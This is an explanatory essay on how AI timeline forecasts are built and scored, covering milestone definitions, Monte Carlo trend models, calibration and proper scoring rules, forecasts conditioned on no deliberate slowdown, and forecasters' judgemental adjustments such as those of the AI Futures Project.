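# How AI timeline forecasts should treat factors they cannot model

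## What an AI timeline forecast measures and what it leaves out

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A full forecast is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the milestone arrives at each possible date. Academics, forecasting platforms, research groups and AI companies publish such estimates, which have changed considerably in a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review, reports that the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

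Many of the influential forecasts come from models that forecasters build by projecting past improvement in computing power, software or test scores forward. These models usually leave out new laws, investor panics and shifts in public opinion, though any of these could move the actual date by years. Forecasters disagree about how to treat these factors.

A timeline forecast gives a date for a milestone, and the choice of milestone can matter more than anything else. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her co-authors, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap reflects a real delay between a capability existing in a laboratory and the economy using it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist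 who predicts no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, avoids the word AGI where it can and uses narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work.

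The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these milestones more precisely, as a model requires. An AC, running on 5% of the company's computing power, must keep the work going as fast as human coders would without any AI. A SAR must also have the "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best. A TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. These definitions specify which event a forecast is dating, although no one could confirm that the event had happened just by looking something up.

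### One distribution, several summaries

Take an invented forecast for some milestone, made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 20% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 11% | 53% |
| 2031 | 8% | 61% |
| 2032 | 6% | 67% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% (2% a year) | 83% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% (1% a year) | 93% |
| After 2050, or never | 7% | 100% |

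The mode, the most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is in the autumn of 2030. The 10th percentile is early in 2028 and the 90th is at the end of 2047, so the middle 80% of the probability spans almost twenty years. There is no average date, because some of the probability is assigned to "never".

The headline "expert predicts 2028" would correctly give the mode of this forecast, but the forecaster thinks there is a 72% chance that the milestone will not be reached by the end of 2028. Newspapers have compared the mode of one year's forecast with the median of the next year's and reported the difference as a change of mind.

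The lopsided shape is typical, partly because the milestone cannot arrive in the past, which limits how early the forecast dates can be but not how late. The AI Futures Project also noted, in reply to a reader, that growth in computing power and staff slows the further ahead one projects, which spreads the later dates over more years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had a median of 2032 for AC and a 90th percentile of 2085.

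### From a trend to a distribution

A trend-based model needs something measurable that has been growing steadily, and a level of it that would amount to the milestone. The simplest recent example comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it keeps doubling at a constant pace. If U₀ is the uplift today, U* the uplift at which an AC exists, and d the doubling time in months, then

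months until AC = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's middle guesses in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But nobody knows today's uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a study by the evaluation group METR, as something like a lower bound, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months. Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which would shorten it to 13 months, though people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

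The forecaster gives each input a range of values. A computer draws one value from every range, calculates the date of the milestone, and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The share of runs that reach the milestone in 2028 is the probability for 2028, and the dates from all the runs form the distribution. The full AI Futures Model works this way with many more inputs. In it, growth in computing power can slow down, AI can speed up AI research, and the trend can steepen as it nears the milestone. Until August 2026, it took its measured trend from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task. But it was unclear how long a horizon an AC would need. Kokotajlo had wondered whether a horizon of one month was enough or whether it had to be a hundred years. The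 group now combines three versions of the model, anchored to uplift, company revenue and time horizon, with most weight on uplift.

A shortcut is to skip the simulation and set every input to its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) warns that the resulting date can differ a good deal from the median of the simulated dates. For example, suppose a milestone needs two ingredients, and each independently has a 50% chance of being ready by 2030. Setting both to their medians gives 2030, but both are ready by then in only about a quarter of simulated runs, so the median simulated date is later.

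This is the model output, however the modeller summarises it, and few forecasters adopt it unchanged. The all-things-considered forecast is what a forecaster believes after correcting for the model's gaps. The judgemental adjustment is the difference between the two when the forecaster sets it by judgement rather than by formula. It can be large. In a review of forecasts made up to 2022, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found a median of 2089 when it averaged explicit models and 2045 when it averaged people's overall judgements. Some of the gap arose because the two averages used different formulas, but the reviewers concluded that people were also drawing on a lot of information or reasoning that none of the models contained.

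### What has no variable in the model

An unquantified driver is a factor that could change the outcome but has no variable or estimate in the forecaster's model. Three kinds matter most for AI timelines.

A policy reaction is the most obvious factor that a timeline forecast leaves out. Suppose an AI system does something alarming in a safety test and a government responds by capping the computing power that a company may use for one training run. Progress would slow, and no one could have predicted this from past trends in uplift or test scores. Laboratories might also agree on a limit among themselves. The commentator Zvi writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that if either happens, timelines get longer.

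Attention and money can shift without government action. If lenders lose confidence and stop financing data centres, the growth of computing power stalls. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit, public backlash, regulation and technical obstacles among the things that could cause another "AI winter", a long lull like those the field has been through before. Like many others, they then assume for most of their analysis that investment and improvement will continue, and they leave the other case undeveloped.

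A narrative effect arises when the story people tell about AI changes what they do. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Investors who believe such a statement provide capital, and rivals who fear falling behind match the spending, so powerful AI may arrive sooner than it would have without the statement. Sarma and colleagues call this a circularity because the firms that invest the most are often the ones with the boldest forecasts, so neither the forecasts nor the spending can count as independent confirmation of the other. The same statement could also alarm a legislature and delay powerful AI.

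Factors that a forecast leaves out differ from both uncertain parameters and mistakes in the model's structure. An uncertain parameter, such as the doubling time of coding uplift, is in the model and has a range that better surveys would narrow. In a structural mistake, the model includes the right variables but connects them with the wrong equation. The forecast published with *AI 2027* had a fault of this kind because it assumed that software improvements never get harder to find. The modellers could fix that by thinking harder about research, but they could not have found out whether a parliament was going to pass a law by doing so or by collecting more data on uplift.

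In practice, the boundaries between these categories are less clear. Whether METR's time horizon will keep growing exponentially or grow faster is a structural question, but the AI Futures Project turned it into a number, the rate at which successive doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the fact that this one number could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. A model can also include only part of a driver. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training runs, and it can now estimate how much delay a cut in computing power would cause, but not how likely any government is to order the cut. The model also omits non-political factors, such as AI that automates the design and production of chips, which could speed up the later stages.

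A wide forecast range may still be too narrow, because the interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile covers only the uncertainties the modeller included. For example, a model with no variable for a moratorium will not produce one in any of ten thousand simulated futures.

### How to mark a probability

Comparing different treatments of these drivers requires a standard for good forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. When she forecasts dates, about half the events should arrive before her medians and about 80% between her 10th and 90th percentiles. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so the arrival of a single AI milestone can neither establish nor refute it. This is one reason Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among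 the field's main weaknesses.

It is also easy to be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. They lack sharpness, which increases as probabilities get closer to 0 or 100%, or as ranges of dates get narrower. Sharpness is useful only if the forecaster is also calibrated.

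Scoring rules reward both at once. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under either rule.

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the same ten events, of which five happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen; he gives the other five a 20% chance, and one happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben scores better because his forecasts are sharper, meaning closer to 0% or 100%. Ana's average Brier score is 0.25 and her average log score is 0.69, where lower is better for both. Ben's Brier score is 0.04 on each of the eight events that went the way he leaned and 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16, and his average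 log score is 0.50.

These two rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If Ana thinks an event is 60% likely and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 80% instead, it worsens to 0.28. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the score were the plain distance between p and o, Ana would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and a better score, 0.40, for falsely claiming certainty.

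The Brier score and the log score differ at extreme probabilities. Someone who gives 1% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The log score is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. If a model leaves out moratoriums and its output implies zero probability for some late date, its log score will be infinite if a moratorium delays the milestone until that date.

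Forecasters have five main ways of dealing with what their models leave out. They can make the forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. They can adjust the model's output by judgement. They can include wars, regulation and other disruptions in the model, with their own probabilities. They can widen the distribution to allow for model errors they cannot identify. Or they can replace the single probability with ranges or scenarios. The choice depends on how large the left-out factors are, whether they would bring AI forward or delay it, whether judgement about them is more accurate than the model alone, and whether anyone can check the result afterwards.

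## Stating the forecast on the condition that no one slows AI down

A forecaster can leave deliberate slowdowns out of the model and tell readers so. Her forecast then gives the chance that a milestone arrives by some date, assuming that neither laboratories nor governments choose to develop AI more slowly than they could. Readers who want a forecast without that assumption have to account for the chance of a slowdown themselves.

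The AI Futures Project openly adopted this approach in August 2026. It admitted that until then it had not made clear whether it was dating milestones in the real world or in a world where nobody intervened. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Dates the group gave before August may therefore rest on different assumptions and not be comparable. From then on, the group would date milestones on the assumption that AI goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The group thought this more informative than trying to account for how likely various levels of slowdown were.

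There is a good argument for stating the forecast on the condition that no one slows AI down. Someone who studies legislatures may well estimate the chance of a new law better than someone who studies training runs. If a forecaster combines technology and politics in one number, her readers can't separate the part based on her expertise from the part that is a guess.

Blending can also hide disagreements. Suppose two forecasters both give a 43% chance that a milestone arrives by 2030. The first puts the chance at 55% without a slowdown and 15% with one, and gives a slowdown a 30% chance of happening. The second puts the chance at 80% without a slowdown and 6% with one, and gives a slowdown a 50% chance. They disagree by 25 percentage points about whether the milestone would arrive by 2030 without a slowdown, and by 20 points about whether a slowdown will happen.

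The conditional figure is also more useful to people deciding whether to slow AI down. A minister considering a cap on training runs wants to know how soon the milestone would arrive if she did nothing. If the forecast already includes the chance that she will act, the date may look comfortably distant only because the forecaster expects her to act.

The AI Futures Project has a particular reason to state this condition, because it campaigns for a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries. Its forecasts describe what happens if nobody takes this advice. To forecast what will happen without that condition, the group would have to estimate its own political success and move its dates later as its warnings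 became more persuasive.

### Recovering the unconditional probability

The law of total probability combines the pieces. If A is the arrival of the milestone by a given date and S is a slowdown, then

P(A) = P(no S) × P(A | no S) + P(S) × P(A | S),

where the vertical bar means "given". For the forecaster who believes 55%, 15% and 30%, this is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.43. The gap between her two conditional figures is 40 points, so every extra ten points on the chance of a slowdown takes four points off the result. Readers who think a slowdown has only a 10% chance should believe 51%, and those who think it has a 60% chance should believe 31%.

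This calculation takes three numbers, and a forecaster who sets slowdowns aside supplies only one. Without the 15%, a reader who accepts the 55% and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30% can only work out a range. The answer lies between 38.5%, if a slowdown would rule out the milestone, and 55%, if a slowdown would make no difference.

The unconditional median date is not an average of the medians with and without a slowdown. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone well past all the dates in question. The reader's median is then the date by which the conditional forecast reaches 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, because half of all futures must reach the milestone by that date, and all of them must come from the 70% without a slowdown. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's conditional median for an Automated Coder was November 2027 and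 his 90th percentile was April 2030, so this reader's median would be between the two. If the chance of such a slowdown were above 50%, the median would depend entirely on how long the slowdown lasted.

Leaving politics out of a forecast works only if someone else estimates the chance of a slowdown, and it isn't obvious where readers would find a good estimate. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post wanted someone to publish matching updates on governance and policy, calling them "half the battle", and someone replied in support. Another commenter, who has done paid forecasting for Metaculus, had been loosely tracking the chance of a pause, but without a detailed model.

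### What counts as a slowdown

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their wording and wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is looser than the one in August, and some events would violate one but not the other.

| Event | August: "as fast as is technically feasible" | November: "no substantial deliberate slowdown" |
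|---|---|---|
| One laboratory pauses some of its training for two weeks | Broken | Probably still holds |
| A treaty stops the largest training runs for two years | Broken | Broken |
| Lenders lose confidence and stop financing data centres | Broken, if read literally | Still holds |
| Local protests delay several data centres by a year | Broken, if read literally | Arguable |

A conditional forecast has to allow for any event that could happen while its condition still holds. An investor panic slows AI down without anyone having decided to, so the November forecasts should include some chance of one. The August forecasts, read literally, don't have to. But the group's only example in August was government intervention, so it may have meant a narrower condition than the one it wrote.

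Read literally, the August condition was false almost at once, because companies chose to go slower than they could have. Two days after the forecasts appeared, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic later reported a pause of its own. But a few weeks hardly matter to these forecasts, since even Kokotajlo's, the most confident of the three, has a middle 80% that covers more than three years. AI progress as a whole was not obviously slow either. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, although we can't tell from a trend measured over many months how much a pause of a few weeks slowed progress.

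People can easily tell when the strict wording is false, but it nearly always will be. The looser wording is much more likely to be true, though people can argue about what counts as "substantial". The looser condition still seemed to hold in early December. Zvi's *AI #197* described a new frontier model from OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the same week as a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of pacing the frontier. Anthropic had taken some steps on its own, but the companies were still releasing stronger models.

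The new wording allows small delays, and that alone should make the dates slightly later. The group's dates instead moved earlier between August and November, so its views about the technology must have changed at least as much as the published dates did.

### Why a conditional probability is not a causal effect

A 55% chance "if there is no slowdown" could mean that 55% of the futures in which nobody slows AI down reach the milestone in time, or that 55% of all futures would reach it in time if something prevented every slowdown. These differ because a slowdown is more likely where AI is advancing fast, since fast progress alarms governments. The futures without a slowdown are therefore disproportionately ones in which AI never improved quickly enough to alarm anyone.

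Some invented numbers show how much this can matter.

| | Technology moves fast | Technology moves slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a slowdown in this case | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone in time, without a slowdown | 91% | 35% |
| Chance of the milestone in time, with a slowdown | 17% | 5% |

These numbers give the same totals as the earlier example. The chance of a slowdown is 30%. The other 70% consists of 25 percentage points of fast futures and 45 of slow ones, so the chance of reaching the milestone without a slowdown is (0.25 × 0.91 + 0.45 × 0.35) / 0.7 = 55%. The same calculation for futures with a slowdown gives 15%.

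If something prevented slowdowns in every future, though, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 63%. If every future had a slowdown, the chance would be 11%. A slowdown therefore lowers the chance by 52 points, but the two conditional probabilities differ by only 40. A minister who took the 40 points as the effect of her policy would underestimate it. The conditional probabilities can also exaggerate the effect, for example if a close race between companies both speeds up the technology and makes a slowdown less likely.

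The law of total probability requires the 55%, but a model with no variable for slowdowns gives the 63%, because it simulates both fast and slow technology as if nobody would intervene. The AI Futures Project's dates are probably closer to the 63% kind of forecast. A reader who put 63% into the formula would get 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 49%, which is almost six points too high. Applying a separate chance of a slowdown to each case corrects the error. That gives 54% if the technology moves fast and 32% if it moves slowly, and the average is 43% again. To do this with a real forecast, readers would need to see the model's individual simulated futures as well as the final distribution.

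The same confusion can arise with published survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports expert forecasts that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. A world with rapid AI progress may also be richer or more peaceful for other reasons, and those could account for some of the difference. The gap of 1.15 million deaths may therefore overstate how many lives rapid progress itself would save that year.

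The institute, which studies how well people and machines forecast, is trying to find out whether AI systems can handle these conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the work based on impressions from conversations with people at the institute. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the institute tested them on conditional questions about a year before the post, they did significantly worse, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The people interviewed expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, and thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better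 measure within a few months.

Causal questions are harder still, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is bad, and the economy then stays bad, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy without having caused it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute's experts suggest adding other relevant facts as conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote, until two forecasts differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but may be manageable for an AI. For a slowdown in AI, the most important fact to hold fixed would be how fast AI was already advancing.

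At least one company already tries something like this, but no study has measured how well it works. The institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare an AI's causal forecasts with the actual effects. This is a good test of whether an AI can tell the two kinds of question apart, though a game contains nothing like the politics of AI regulation.

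FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* uses the example of a policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on frontier AI training. The company, which sells AI forecasts, argues that an ordinary conditional question would give her a correlation when she wants to know what her choice would cause. Its alternative product assumes that one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it would be hard to reverse. One policymaker's decision to back a pause might meet these assumptions, but a slowdown as a whole fits them badly because it depends on several companies and governments, any of which could reverse its decision. The company's documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, still recommends the ordinary conditional question for conditions that the user does not control.

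### When the condition fails or disappears

If a forecast's condition fails, nobody can score the forecast. Prediction markets refund the bets when this happens. If governments ordered a long pause in March 2027, for example, the November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would be void, and nobody could use it to tell a careful forecaster from a reckless one.

Part of the answer is to score other predictions from the same model before that happens. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then concluded from METR's report that this had probably happened, and began to investigate why their model had been wrong. They found the problem within three months, without waiting for any milestone. But the forecasts that can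 still be scored are not a random sample. If slowdowns mostly happen when technology moves fast, they remove a disproportionate number of the cases in which an early date would have been right. In the invented example, a forecaster who correctly gave the milestone a 63% chance would see it arrive in only 55% of the cases that could be scored, so she would look overconfident.

Vague conditions also make it easy to excuse a mistake. Something always slows AI down a little, so if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, forecasters who predicted one by then will be able to blame some pause. They can guard against this by saying in advance who would have to slow down, and for how long, for the forecast not to count. They could also subtract the delay from the forecast's error instead of discarding the forecast. If pauses delay AI by six weeks, they can explain why a forecast was six weeks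 early, but not why it was two years early. The AI Futures Model could help estimate the delay.

Forecasts do lose their conditions, and forecasters are partly responsible. The title of the November post said, without the condition, that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Kokotajlo also left the condition out when he made the same claim in a message that Zvi quoted. The headline of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, said that a super AI researcher might arrive next year, and the condition appeared only in the body of the article.

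Leaving out the condition can change the conclusion. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2027, a Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely than not to arrive that year only if the probability without a slowdown is above 71%. "Likely" could mean a much lower probability than that. Zvi put the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50% without mentioning a condition, and in the next sentence discussed 2028 on the assumption that "we do nothing to slow down". Readers can't be sure how much of his disagreement with the group is about technology and how much about politics.

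A forecaster could reduce the damage by always printing unconditional figures next to the conditional one. She could show the results for a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of a slowdown and let readers choose the probability they believe, so she would not have to choose one herself. She would still have to estimate how likely the milestone was with a slowdown, but that is partly a technical question, and she is well placed to answer it.

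### A median that assumes AGI will arrive

Some forecasts depend on conditions unrelated to slowdowns. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from April and May 2026. One of its headings gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, but that date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%.

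The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event experts were forecasting was more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system existed.

The institute gives chances of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. With an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median in about 2057 or 2058. Quoting the 2050 median without its condition therefore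 makes AGI seem seven or eight years closer than the panel's answers imply. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance of arrival, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional chance by that year is also 40%.

These results are approximate because the expert who gave the median probability of arrival may not be the one who gave the median date. To get an exact figure, the institute would have to combine each person's two answers before taking the median.

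The panel's 2050 is also not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates, even if both groups used the same definition of AGI, because the panel's condition excludes only futures in which AGI fails to arrive before 2100. A future in which a twenty-year moratorium delayed AGI from 2045 to 2065 would still count towards the panel's median and make it later, but the AI Futures Project would exclude that future.

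## Adjusting a model's output by judgement

A forecaster can account for factors her model leaves out, such as politics and money, by using her judgement to move the forecast date or widen the range. She can allow for almost anything this way, but other people will find the adjustment hard to check.

The case for adjusting a model's output is that forecasters know things their models leave out. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to expect a shortage of training data, but her model has no variable for data. If she publishes the raw output, she is treating the effect of the shortage as zero, which is also a judgement, and one she believes is wrong. If she instead adds a six-month delay, her guess may be badly off, but she thinks it is closer to the truth than zero.

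A forecast relies on judgement even if nobody adjusts the model's output, because many of the inputs are themselves judgements. When the AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025, it said that data supported only some of the parameter values and that the rest were intuitive guesses. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives an example. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that coding uplift minus 1 was doubling about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly because two researchers he respects felt that growth was slower. It would be odd to let him correct an input this way but not the output.

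Judgement and model can also correct each other. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that coding would be automated sooner than the model implied. He thought his intuition had served him well in the past, but he decided it was probably wrong this time and mostly went with the model. The group's best guess was that extrapolating trends had a better record than intuition alone, though they still gave intuition some weight.

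### Eli Lifland's adjustments

Lifland has published his forecasts and his reasons for them in unusual detail. In 2021 he put the median for transformative AI at about 2060. He was generally assuming that people who work on AI safety lean towards early dates, and he corrected for this. A year later he moved to about 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU. By April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, his median for AGI was 2031.

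The model behind *AI 2027* predicted when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive, a milestone somewhat more demanding than an Automated Coder. An SC would match a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and copied 30 times. The model's two variants had medians of 2027 and 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. The AI Futures Project later explained that he gave some weight to the model "being confused, a poor framework, missing factors, etc." and some to other methods, most of which pointed to later dates. He then added a year to get his date for TED-AI.

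The group replaced this model in December 2025. With every input at its median and time horizons growing faster than exponentially, the old time-horizon variant had put the SC in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five extra years to a smaller boost from AI that helps with research before coding is fully automated. The old model's boost was too large partly because of a bug and partly because the model assumed, without its makers noticing, that software never gets harder to improve. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need each added about a year.

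Lifland concluded that he had been right to distrust the old model, and he adjusted the new model's output too. He moved the median for an Automated Coder (AC) from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He did this to allow for a possible shortage of data and for undiscovered mistakes, though he expected fewer mistakes than before because the group had tested this model more thoroughly.

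He moved the TED-AI date in the opposite direction, to about a year and a half before the model's, to allow for the automation of chip-making and the wider economy, neither of which is in the model. The two adjustments are consistent because both shorten the gap between AC and TED-AI. The medians were between five and six years apart in the model and two and a half years apart in his own forecast. He also raised the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years, from 43% to 60%.

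The table lists these adjustments with those of his colleagues Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead. A dash means the update's summary gave only one figure. "About" marks a date calculated from the published adjustment.

| Milestone | Update | Forecaster | Model output | All-things-considered forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | Apr 2025 | Lifland | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 | Possible mistakes, missing factors, other methods |
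| AC | Dec 2025 | Lifland | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Possible mistakes, shortage of data |
| AC | Dec 2025 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Same median, wider range | Arguments in both directions |
| AC | Apr 2026 | Lifland | – | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| AC | Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | – | Mid-2028 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| AC | Aug 2026 | Lifland | Earlier than Jan 2030 | Jan 2030 | Possible mistakes, shortage of data |
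| AC | Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | About Dec 2027 | Nov 2027 | Pace of real events compared with *AI 2027* |
| AC | Aug 2026 | Halstead | 70% by Jan 2030 | 60% by Jan 2030 | Model too confident |
| SAR | Nov 2026 | All | Feb 2027 or later, after filtering | Likely in 2027 | METR's report, several simple extrapolations |
| TED-AI | Jul 2025 | Lifland | – | 2033 | Corrections to the model, evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down |
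| TED-AI | Nov 2025 | Lifland | – | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| TED-AI | Jan 2026 | Lifland | About mid-2036 | Jan 2035 | No automation of hardware or the economy in the model |
| TED-AI | Apr 2026 | Lifland | – | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than expected |
| TED-AI | Nov 2026 | All | – | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's report, several simple extrapolations |

The three forecasters adjust in different ways. Kokotajlo's December adjustment kept the median the same but made both very early and very late dates more likely. He also mentioned private information that pushed him towards earlier dates, and readers can't check an adjustment based on it.

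Halstead turned part of his judgement into a rule, which the AI Futures Project described in August 2026. For each simulated future, he randomly picked a maximum gap between AC and TED-AI of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, each equally likely, and shortened any longer gap to that maximum. This stood in for the automation of hardware, which the model leaves out. He also gave each future a 25% chance of a six-month minimum gap, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks. The numbers are still guesses, but another forecaster could rerun the simulation with different ones.

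In November, Lifland and colleagues used new evidence to partly correct their model's output. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. Fewer than 4% of even Kokotajlo's runs had contained such a large speed-up, so fewer than 400 out of 10,000 would remain. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in the remaining runs was February 2027, and it moved later when the group also required a smaller speed-up in May. Filtering is mechanical, but it works well only if the model's equations are sound. If they are wrong, the remaining runs may be the ones in which other inputs offset the error by chance. The group suspected that its parameters or equations were wrong but had not determined what the problem was.

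The November update also makes it harder to say whether Lifland's first adjustment was good. In December 2025, and again in August 2026, he wrote that his 2030 forecast for the SC looked more accurate than the model's December 2028. Three months later, as Zvi quotes him, his median for a SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Since the group expects a SAR to arrive after the automation of coding, his latest view implies that the faulty model of April 2025 was closer than his correction of it. Neither milestone had arrived by November 2026, so we can only compare his forecasts with later ones, and he may change his mind again.

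### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal argued that a model should have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before people base decisions on it, and that the AI 2027 models had neither.

One of the main targets was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In that version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in a little over four years, whether it starts at an hour or at a second. If a forecaster gives this curve a large share of the probability, that choice largely determines the forecast, and measurements of today's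 AI make little difference.

titotal declined to offer a replacement. Any alternative model would probably be very shaky as well, and precise yearly forecasts would only "cement overconfidence". The better course was to look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could do great harm if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

Neither model variant included events such as a war or a recession, so Lifland allowed for them by judgement, along with everything else the models left out. Readers can't tell from his 2030 median how many of the extra months account for a possible war and how many for a possible bug.

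The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the group never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that its forecasters also considered other evidence. They thought that excluding intuitive estimates would leave out relevant factors.

It is reasonable to adjust a model's date for factors the model leaves out, but people tend to stay too close to the number they start from. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) by spinning a wheel of numbers before asking people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. If a random number can influence estimates this way, a date from an elaborate simulation probably can too. A forecaster could guard against this by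 writing down her own date before she runs the model.

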